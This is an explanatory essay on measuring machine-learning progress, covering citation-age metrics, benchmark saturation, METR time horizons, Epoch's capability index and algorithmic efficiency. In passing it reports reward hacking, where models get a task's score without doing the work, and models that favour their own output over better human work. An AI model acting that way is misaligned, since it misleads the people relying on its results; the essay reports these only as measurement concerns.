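# How fast machine learning progresses, and why it builds on recent work

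## What do a rate of progress and the age of a reference measure?

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which a program learns a task from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Chatbots, image generators, speech recognition and most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI) use it. The field has a reputation for speed. Its systems get much better each year, and its papers supposedly build mostly on work from the past few years.

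In a 2022 account of the field, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside wrote that better methods arrive every so often and make most of the earlier ones obsolete. *Confronting the Myth of Rapid Obsolescence in Computing Research*, written in 2009, before the current boom, reports that scientists commonly believed this about computing in general. The article disagrees, arguing that computing research aged no faster than research in other fields, judging by how long people kept citing it.

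Both positions assume that the age of a field's references indicates how fast the field moves. But a field could keep citing new papers without making progress, or advance quickly by building on decades-old work. So it helps to measure the improvement of the systems and the age of the cited work separately, and to specify what each measurement counts.

### Models, benchmarks and doubling times

A machine-learning model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program sets them by giving the model an example, comparing its output with the desired output, working out which way to change each parameter to shrink the error, changing them all slightly, and repeating this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the first stage of training is guessing the next fragment of text across a large share of what people have written. Developers then train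 it further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers or on problems where a computer can check the result. Developers don't write the resulting skills in by hand, so nobody knows quite what a new model can do until someone tests it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so researchers can use it to compare systems from different years. ImageNet, which shaped a lot of research on computer vision, is a collection of labelled photographs, and a model's score is the share of unseen photographs that it labels correctly. Scores can't exceed 100%, so if the best score rises from 40% to 80%, no later model can double it again. Once the best systems all score near the top, the benchmark is saturated, and researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart.

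People who want a long-run rate therefore look for a quantity with no ceiling, such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. If the quantity doubles every *d* months, its doubling time is *d* months. It doubles 12/*d* times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) each year.

| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
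|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 months | 1.43 | 2.7 times | 7.2 times |
| 7 months | 1.71 | 3.3 times | 10.8 times |
| 3.6 months | 3.33 | 10 times | 102 times |

Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth, which is why 7 months and 3.6 months are much further apart than they sound.

A doubling time can be calculated from data by dividing the months elapsed by the number of doublings. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and 30,709 in 2026. That is growth of 3.4 times, or 1.75 doublings, in 60 months, which gives a doubling time of about 34 months. But submissions rose by 42% in the last of those years alone, and at that pace they would double in about 24 months. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because a doubling time from two endpoints assumes steady growth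 between them. When growth is speeding up, the result depends on the starting date. Neither result shows whether twice the submissions amounts to twice the progress, and the same limit applies to doublings of training compute.

### From preprint to conference

In most sciences, researchers publish finished results in journals. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that computer science treats conferences as a final place of publication, that these conferences review full papers, and that researchers often rate them as highly as journals or higher.

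A machine-learning paper usually becomes public well before that, when its authors post the manuscript as a preprint, typically on the free server arXiv. Anyone can then read it, cite it and build on it, though no reviewer has approved it. Around the same time, the authors submit it to a conference such as the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Review there is double-blind, which ICML defines as reviewers and authors not knowing each other's identities, although a preprint with names on it can reveal the authors. Reviewers read the paper and recommend a decision, an area chair weighs their reports, and more senior chairs make the final decision.

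Publishing at a conference takes months. For ICML 2026, full papers were due on 28 January and the conference opened on 6 July. For 2027, ICML plans a deadline of 22 January, decisions on 3 May and a conference from 31 July. At ICLR, another of the main conferences, decisions come three to four months after the deadline, according to *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026). Most papers aren't accepted on a given try. ICML 2026 accepted 26.6% of its 24,661 submissions, as Kim and colleagues report. Researchers can revise a rejected paper and submit it elsewhere, and meanwhile the preprint stays online and can go on collecting citations.

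The age of a reference is slightly harder to measure when a paper appears first as a preprint and later at a conference. A preprint from November 2025 that appears at a conference in July 2026 has two publication years. If a 2026 paper cites it, the reference is one year old or zero years old, depending on which version the database lists. A one-year difference isn't negligible in a field whose references may be only a few years old.

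### The age of a reference

The age of a citation is the citing paper's publication year minus the cited paper's. *Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024), a study of citing habits across 20 fields, gives the example of a 2020 paper with two references, from 2010 and 2000. The citations are 10 and 20 years old, so their mean age is 15 years.

When there are several references, their ages can be summarized in one number in different ways. The mean is the sum of the ages divided by the number of references. The median is the middle value when the ages are put in order. The old-citation share is the fraction of references that are at least ten years old. The Price index, named after the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, is the fraction under five years old. Price hoped it would separate the hard sciences from the soft ones and from nonscience, but *The Citation Culture*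 recounts that later research found this too simple.

Suppose a 2026 paper has five references, from 2025, 2024, 2023, 2021 and 2016. Now suppose its authors replace the 2016 reference with Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence.

| | With the 2016 paper | With the 1950 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Ages in years | 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 76 |
| Mean age | 21/5 = 4.2 | 87/5 = 17.4 |
| Median age | 3 | 3 |
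| Old-citation share | 1/5 = 20% | 1/5 = 20% |
| Price index | 3/5 = 60% | 3/5 = 60% |

Swapping one reference quadruples the mean but leaves the median unchanged, because the middle reference is still the one from 2023. The two shares don't change either, since a reference counts as old whether it is ten years old or seventy-six. The median and the Price index are more direct tests than the mean of whether papers rest mostly on recent work, because "mostly" refers to how many references are recent, not how old the oldest one is.

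The shares also have a weakness, because they depend on the exact cut-off age. *The Citation Culture* counts every reference less than six years old in the Price index. That rule includes the 2021 paper and raises the index from 60% to 80%. Wahle and colleagues count citations as old only when they are *more* than ten years old, which would cut the old share of the original list from 20% to zero. A list of five references exaggerates the effect, but in a real literature many references can fall in a single year, so two studies with different cut-offs measure different quantities.

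Converting one measure into another doesn't work well either. It would if reference ages followed a simple exponential curve, with the number of references falling by the same fraction for each year further back. The mean *m* would then determine the other measures, with a median of about 0.69*m* and a share under five years of 1 − e^(−5/*m*). For the list with Turing in it, those formulas give a median of 12 years and a Price index of 25%, but the true values are 3 years and 60%. Egghe (1997) proved in *Price index and its relation to the mean and median reference age* that, under exponential ageing, the Price index is a function of the mean, and also of the median. Under a lognormal curve, which Egghe considered more realistic, the mean or the median only narrows the Price index to a range.

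Part of the difficulty is that some references point to work that a paper directly extends, while others acknowledge foundations. Milojević (2012), in *How are academic age, productivity and collaboration related to citing behavior*, tried to separate them with a modified Price index, which divides the number of references less than five years old by the number from the last ten years. The Turing list has four references from the last ten years, and three are less than five years old, so its modified index is 75%. Milojević reasoned that a field's habit of citing its classics shouldn't make its current research look slow. That seems right, although the modified index can't show whether researchers have stopped reading the classics.

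The average age of references also depends on what is averaged. Wahle and colleagues take the mean within each paper first and then average across papers, so every paper counts equally. Pooling all the references instead gives more weight to papers with long reference lists. Suppose one paper has two references, aged 10 and 20 years, and another has eight, all aged 2. Averaging the papers gives (15 + 2)/2 = 8.5 years, while pooling the references gives 46/10 = 4.6 years.

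References also get older while a manuscript waits to be published. *Confronting the Myth of Rapid Obsolescence in Computing Research* found an average delay of 20 months at computing journals and eight months at computing conferences. If two groups of researchers had identical reading habits, but one published in journals and the other at conferences, the first group's references would therefore be about a year older. The delays come from a list assembled in 2003, so the gap may well be different now, but the bias toward older references in journals matters for any comparison between machine learning and fields that publish mainly in journals.

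### Citing and cited half-lives

Much of the older evidence on reference ages consists of half-lives, which the data company Clarivate publishes for individual journals. Clarivate's *A Closer Look at Cited and Citing Half-Lives* defines two kinds, whose names are easy to confuse.

- The **citing half-life** looks back from a journal's own reference lists. It is the median age of all the references that the journal's papers made in one year.
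- The **cited half-life** describes how old a journal's papers are when other people use them. It is the median age of all the citations that the journal received in one year, to papers from any year.

Clarivate displays anything above ten years simply as ">10", so the figures can't distinguish a journal at 11 years from one at 40.

A published half-life includes a fraction of a year, so it can be up to a year higher than the plain median age of the same citations. Clarivate's *Cited Half-Life* gives the example of a journal whose 2015 citations reach their halfway point among those to its 2011 papers, with 60 on the younger side and 40 on the older. The half-life is 4.6 years, which is four full years (2012 to 2015) plus 0.6 of 2011. Subtracting 2011 from 2015 would give a median age of 4. A small difference between a half-life in one study and a median in another may therefore come only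 from how they were calculated.

A single journal's two half-lives can differ widely. *Confronting the Myth of Rapid Obsolescence in Computing Research* gives *Communications of the ACM*, a long-running computing magazine, a cited half-life of more than ten years and a citing half-life of 5.5 years. Its articles cited fairly recent work, while other researchers were still citing its old papers. The Journal of Epidemiology and Global Health's *Cited & Citing Half-Life* page shows the reverse for 2019, with a cited half-life of 3.9 years and a citing half-life of 7.0 years.

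A journal's citing and cited half-lives can disagree because they describe different sets of citations. The citing half-life depends on what the journal's authors read, while the cited half-life depends on its back catalogue and on what everybody else reads. A six-year-old journal has no ten-year-old papers to be cited, however far back its authors' references go. Clarivate counts citations rather than distinct cited papers, so a few famous old articles can keep a cited half-life high for decades. *Communications of the ACM* published Edgar Codd's 1970 paper on relational databases, and classics like it probably explain much of the gap between the journal's two half-lives.

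The two half-lives mostly agree across whole disciplines. In the same 2009 article, the correlation between them was 0.90, and the correlation between the citing half-life and the Price index was −0.89 (negative because younger references mean a higher index). Either half-life is therefore good enough for a rough ranking of fields, but the citing half-life is the relevant one for the claim that machine-learning papers build on recent work, because it is calculated from the references in those papers.

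Neither figure tracks a particular paper over time. Traag (2022), in *Citation models and research evaluation*, distinguishes between studies that look back from reference lists and studies that pick a set of papers and count their citations in each year after publication. The cited half-life uses a single year's citations to a journal's papers of every age, so it depends on how many papers the journal published in each earlier year as well as on how long papers continue to be cited.

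Even a study that follows papers forward would only record when people stopped citing them, and people stop for different reasons. Traag lists several: a better result replaced the work, the field abandoned the whole approach, the work was wrong, or it became such common knowledge that nobody cites it anymore. Economists, for example, constantly use the Nash equilibrium and don't need to cite John Nash.

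## How fast have machine learning systems improved from year to year?

The simplest evidence is how models from different dates score on the same benchmark. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic disciplines. When Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam*, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%.

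The ARC-AGI tests are puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In May 2025, *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's model o3. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%. ARC-AGI-3 has interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. When it launched in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

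In that last pair of scores, one model gained 30 points on one benchmark from a change in the software around it, so the other scores may also depend partly on the setup. The setup can change the ranking of models too, since *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. The 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam is a score with tools, so some of the gain since early 2025 probably comes from the tools. Still, changes in setup alone probably can't explain the rise from 3% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, since nobody achieved that gain with the models of 2025.

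### Percentage points near a ceiling

These scores clearly show that the systems improved, but they are a poor guide to the rate, because a percentage point doesn't mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. The standard example is ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs. In its yearly contest, an entry made an error when the right label was not among its five best guesses. The winning error rate was 15.3% in 2012, 6.7% in 2014 and 2.25% in 2017. It fell by 4.3 percentage points a year from 2012 to 2014, but only about a third as fast, 1.5 points a year, from 2014 to 2017. Yet researchers removed a similar share of the remaining errors each year, about 34% in the first period and 30% in the second.

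Researchers often plotted ImageNet progress as the logarithm of the error. On this scale, halving the error covers the same distance whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and the ImageNet results fall close to a straight line. The scale also suits practical use, since someone who has to correct a model's mistakes has half as much work when accuracy rises from 98% to 99%. It eventually stops being a good measure of progress, because some photographs have wrong or ambiguous labels and no model can get the error down to zero.

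Log error understates progress at the bottom of the scale. A model that goes from 1% to 10% on a hard exam answers ten times as many questions correctly, but its error only falls from 99% to 90%. The odds of a correct answer, *p*/(1 − *p*), work equally well at both ends. A score of 50% has odds of 1, 90% has odds of 9, and 10% has odds of 1/9.

| Benchmark | Scores | Points gained | Error divided by | Odds multiplied by |
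|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% to 74.2% | 66 | 3.6 | 33 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% to 95.8% | 93 | 23 | 740 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra | under 1% to 70.3% | over 69 | over 3.3 | over 230 |

These scores don't show that models improved twenty times as much at grid puzzles as at exam questions, because the size of a gain also depends on how much a benchmark's items vary in difficulty. A modest improvement can take a model from failing nearly all the items to passing nearly all of them if they are about equally hard, but it moves the score only a little if they range from easy to almost impossible. Designers also throw out questions that current models can answer, so a new benchmark usually starts near zero, and researchers lose interest in it once the best models get near the top. A list of famous benchmarks will therefore contain many steep climbs whatever the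 underlying rate of improvement.

### How METR measures a time horizon

One way around the ceiling is to measure how long a task a model can complete. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, proposed this in its March 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*.

1. METR assembles tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, so that a newcomer could do it from the instructions.
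2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed, one in one hour and one in four, the task's length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.
3. It gives the same tasks to a model, with six separate runs per task, and records each run as a success or a failure. Staff check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means getting the score without doing the work.
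4. It fits a curve to the model's results, with task length along the bottom and the probability of success up the side. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write out the curve. If *p* is the probability that a model completes a task that takes people *t* minutes, then

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

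The left side is the logarithm of the odds, and α and β are numbers fitted for each model. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the log odds by β. At a probability of 50%, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the horizon is the *t* for which log₂ *t* = α/β.

Suppose the fit gives α = 3.6 and β = 0.6. Then log₂ *t* = 6 at the 50% horizon, so the horizon is 2⁶ = 64 minutes. The model has a 77% chance of completing a 16-minute task and a 23% chance of completing a 256-minute one. At a stricter 80% threshold, where the log odds are 1.39, its horizon is about 13 minutes.

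A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people who are new to them, not how long the model works. Someone who already knows a codebase could probably do the equivalent job faster, so METR compares the figure to the work of a new hire or a freelancer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents work several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded on every run for roughly a third, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

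### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, meaning they could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR plotted the horizons of leading models since 2019 against their release dates and found that the horizon had doubled about every 7 months. Over that period, models went from doing only tasks of a few seconds to doing some tasks of several hours, a range no single percentage score could cover.

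METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the estimates. METR had expanded the task set from 170 to 228, fixed or dropped some faulty tasks, and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It then refitted the trend from different starting years.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Yearly growth, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
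| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The first row doesn't change partly because METR kept its old estimates for the models from before 2023. In the other two rows, estimated progress became faster, although the models were largely the same. On the revised tasks, the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This made the trend line steeper because the GPT-4 versions are near its start and GPT-5 is near its end. METR thinks the revised set is better overall, but suspects that it measures a slightly different trend because its tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

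METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The faster pace seems to have begun around 2024, and the drop in estimated doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 between early 2025 and late 2026 mostly confirmed it. The 7-month figure was an average over a period that included several slower years. METR's January fits to recent models had already given doubling times of 131 and 89 days, and 3.6 months is about 110 days. A rough calculation from endpoints is consistent with this. Going from one hour to 27 hours takes 4.75 doublings, which over 20 months works out to 4.2 months per doubling, though the two horizons come from different task sets.

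Individual horizon estimates are not very reliable for the strongest models of early 2026. METR measured how long humans took on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. A model that succeeds at nearly everything also leaves few failures from which to estimate the task length at which it would succeed half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its task set couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is why it needed harder tasks.

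The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons are. If every human time were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, and the slope wouldn't change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the spread between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not address the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to its better professionals, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and distort the slope as well as the horizons.

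Nguyen and Fithian object to a more basic assumption behind METR's curve, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how difficulty changes with human time, without making that assumption. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rose. Outside that range, it rose by close to the same amount with each doubling, as METR assumes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

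This matters for the speed-up because the leading models crossed the flat stretch during the same years. On the revised tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes in early 2025. Some of the steep growth between them may come from the tasks. That effect can't explain the growth from one hour to 27 hours, which happened on the part of the scale where METR's assumption holds up reasonably well, at least as far as the older and shorter tasks can show. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth itself.

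### One scale for many benchmarks

Time horizons need a special set of tasks and a lot of paid human work. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, has a cheaper approach that reuses scores other people have already published. The difficulty is that few models have taken the same benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together. Their equation is

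score = σ(*a*(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is a slope that depends on how widely the difficulty of the benchmark's items varies. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A benchmark whose items are all about equally hard has a large *a*, so scores on it shoot from the floor to the ceiling over a short range of capability.

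An invented example shows how the method compares models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark, and model B scores 62% on a hard one. A third model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one. The example assumes that both benchmarks have a slope of 1 and that the easy one has a difficulty of 0.

- The third model's 88% puts its capability at 2, because σ(2) = 0.88.
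- Its 50% on the hard benchmark means that the hard benchmark's difficulty is also 2.
- Model A's capability is 1, because σ(1) = 0.73.
- Model B's is 2.5, because σ(2.5 − 2) = 0.62.

Model B is well ahead, despite its lower score. Real scores never fit this neatly, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit doesn't use release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

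The equation depends only on the difference between *C* and *D*, so the zero point and the size of a unit can be chosen freely. On the public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores 130 and GPT-5 from August 2025 scores 150. A point has no meaning outside that scale. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons and found that capability closely tracked the logarithm of the horizon, with an R² of 0.85. By their conversion, the average improvement of frontier models, 0.55 of the paper's units a year, multiplies the horizon by about 7.6 a year, so it doubles roughly every 4 months. A straight line on the capability index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in METR's measure, and people who call progress "linear" may be describing the same models as people who call it "exponential".

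The method's main assumption is that one number can represent everything a model does. Ho and colleagues say that this is false and that they adopted it for simplicity. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows how much a single number can hide. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored 170 when only mathematics benchmarks were used, but 164 when only software engineering benchmarks were used, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The six-point difference between Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores equals about five months of progress at the recent rate.

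### Did progress speed up in 2024?

A continuous scale makes it possible to test whether the pace has changed. Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a new record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025, and fitted two connected straight lines to their scores, trying 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet. The best fit had them meeting on 8 April 2024, with scores rising 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. The same kind of analysis on METR's data found a smaller speed-up, of about 40%, in October 2024.

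Epoch had only 17 data points, so it resampled them at random 2,000 times to see how much its estimates varied. The 90% intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. So some acceleration is fairly well supported, but April 2024 is closer to a best guess than a finding. In 90% of the resamples, two lines with a bend also beat a single line on a standard measure that penalizes extra complexity. However, Epoch didn't compare them with a curve that steepens gradually, so this test can't show whether anything in particular happened in 2024.

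The main rival explanation is that OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and the training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, using index data as of 1 September 2026. The frontier of reasoning models had advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

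Suppose one kind of model improves by 6 points a year and a second kind, which arrives later, by 14. A chart of the best model at each date will bend upward when the second kind takes the lead, and a single curve drawn through all the records will look like acceleration, even though each kind improves at a constant rate. If progress is truly accelerating, the rate will keep rising, but if the field switched to a kind of model that improves faster, the rate should stay at its new level until that kind stops improving or something replaces it.

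Epoch's figures don't show a true acceleration within the newer group. The record rose by 13.4 points in the 329 days from o1-mini to GPT-5, and by 12.5 points in the 306 days from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. Both rates are about 15 points a year. Epoch's straight line, if extended, reaches 166 in late September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, which was out by late October, scored 166. Progress may have accelerated at Anthropic, where METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found capabilities advancing at roughly twice the earlier rate, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

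Scores also jumped when reasoning models arrived. On the day o1-mini appeared, the trend line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 points and the line for other models at 132.6. That 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the older rate. A fit that doesn't allow for a jump will show it as a steeper slope instead.

The most thorough comparison is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It tested eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, by fitting each to earlier models and predicting later ones. It used four measures: the capability index, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics index, and an index made from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Several steepening curves predicted almost as well,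 so the data don't rule out a true acceleration.

On WeirdML, a single straight line fit the scores best, which means there was no sign of a speed-up. Epoch suggests that this is because the benchmark allows only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in reinforcement learning. WeirdML also had only about a year of scores from before the reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect. If Epoch's explanation is right, the result is decent evidence that the speed-up on other benchmarks came from a change in the kind of model, since a general acceleration should have shown up on WeirdML too.

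Two features of the data weaken the case that reasoning models sped up progress. First, Epoch classed every model up to GPT-4.5, in February 2025, as non-reasoning, except for seven named models, and every later model as reasoning. The two groups overlap for less than six months, so nobody can tell whether non-reasoning models would have started improving faster too. Second, the label "reasoning model" covers several changes that happened at once: developers used more reinforcement learning, models wrote out their reasoning, and companies used more computing power on each answer.

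The starting point also affects the comparison. Epoch's slower line begins with GPT-4, which was 3 points above the line when it came out in March 2023. Starting from an unusually strong model makes the following two years look slow. The analysis whose data start in December 2021 includes the rapid gains before GPT-4, so its rate for the earlier period is 8 points a year instead of 6. Both analyses put the recent rate at 14 or 15 points a year, so the size of the speedup depends on how one treats GPT-4.

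### Where progress has been slower

Most of the measures on which progress sped up test mathematics or programming. Progress on other machine learning problems has varied widely in speed, and on some it has stalled for years.

Object detection is the task of finding every object in a photograph and drawing a box around it. MegDet, which won the 2017 contest on a widely used collection of photographs called COCO, had an average precision of 52.5 out of 100. In 2020 a leading system, EfficientDet, reached 55.1. Winning scores had previously risen by several points a year, but this gain of under three points took about two and a half years. (Contest entries combine several models, which raises the 2017 figure a little.) In 2021 the Swin Transformer, which applied a design from language models to images, reached 58.7. Progress sped up again when researchers changed the method, much as the index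 began to rise faster when developers changed the kind of model.

Adversarial robustness has improved even more slowly. An attacker can alter a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and a model that labelled the original correctly will often mislabel the altered version. The best models correctly label nearly all the unaltered images in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. A well-known defence from 2017 kept accuracy at about 45% under attack. In 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached a record 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The error rate therefore fell by about 10% a year, compounded, compared with 30% or more in the ImageNet contest. Both problems involve classifying photographs with similar models, and the periods overlap, so fast progress on one problem in a field doesn't guarantee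 fast progress on the others.

In late 2026 the most important gap is between tasks with a checkable answer and open-ended ones. Reinforcement learning requires each attempt to be graded. A computer can run a program or check a proof thousands of times an hour, but it can't easily judge whether a research plan was a good idea, and finding out may take a year. METR's time horizon has the same limitation by design, since it only includes tasks that a computer can score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

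METR's November 2026 update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models of the same generation could complete 27-hour programming tasks half the time. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

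In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) ran a similar test using tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held models to the standard Epoch expects of human work. They did this because designers usually calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI rather than people and choose tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models with the test in mind. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

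In November Epoch tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings in their own results, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two were roughly level on the capability index, so the index can't measure whatever separated them on these tasks.

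The same scores make it hard to argue that progress on open-ended work is simply slow. Anthropic's best result rose from 65% to 82% between reports published about three weeks apart, a big step on any benchmark, while OpenAI's did not change. Two rounds of hand grading are far too few to estimate a doubling time. There is also no agreed equivalent of human working time for the quality of a research plan, so nobody can yet compare this progress directly with the 3.6-month figure.

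## How much of the improvement comes from computing power, new methods and AI-assisted research?

Developers can make a better model by training it with more computing power or by finding methods that get more out of the same power. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying training compute by the efficiency of the methods, relative to those of a reference year. For example, a model trained with 100 units of compute and methods three times as efficient has an effective compute of 300 units.

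If training compute grows 4-fold each year and methods become 3 times as efficient each year, effective compute, the product of the two, grows 12-fold in one year and 144-fold in two. At these rates, compute doubles every 6 months, the efficiency of methods every 7.6 months, and effective compute every 3.3 months. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, so compute's share of the growth is log 4/log 12, or 56%, and methods supply the other 44%.

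The example is close to actual estimates. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year and that spending on hardware grows 2.5 times a year. Together, these increase computing 3.75 times a year, roughly the rate at which the largest training runs have grown. Multiplying by 3 for better methods gives 11.25, which they round down to 10.

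When AI systems write code or design experiments, they mainly help researchers find better methods sooner. The contribution of AI-assisted research therefore shows up as faster growth in the methods factor, not as a third factor in this product.

### Estimating algorithmic progress

The most straightforward way to measure the gain from new methods is to retrain models from different years and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same performance. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image classifiers in 2020. They found that matching AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019 than it had originally, so the compute required had halved about every 15 months.

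Retraining is a lot of work, so later researchers fitted statistical models to results that others had already published. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) did so for ImageNet in *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* and found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 9 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, extended the approach to text. They started from a known relationship between a language model's size, its training data and its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text:

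*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the amount of training text. *E* is the loss that no model can remove, and *A*, *B*, α and β are fitted numbers. Ho and colleagues accounted for algorithmic progress by replacing *N* and *D* with "effective" versions that grow exponentially with the year. A 2020 model then counts as larger than a 2015 model with the same number of parameters, and the fit to the data determines how much larger.

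Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations, so the growth rates of effective model size and effective data add. If effective model size doubles every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute grows by 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8 of a doubling each month, so it doubles every 8 months.

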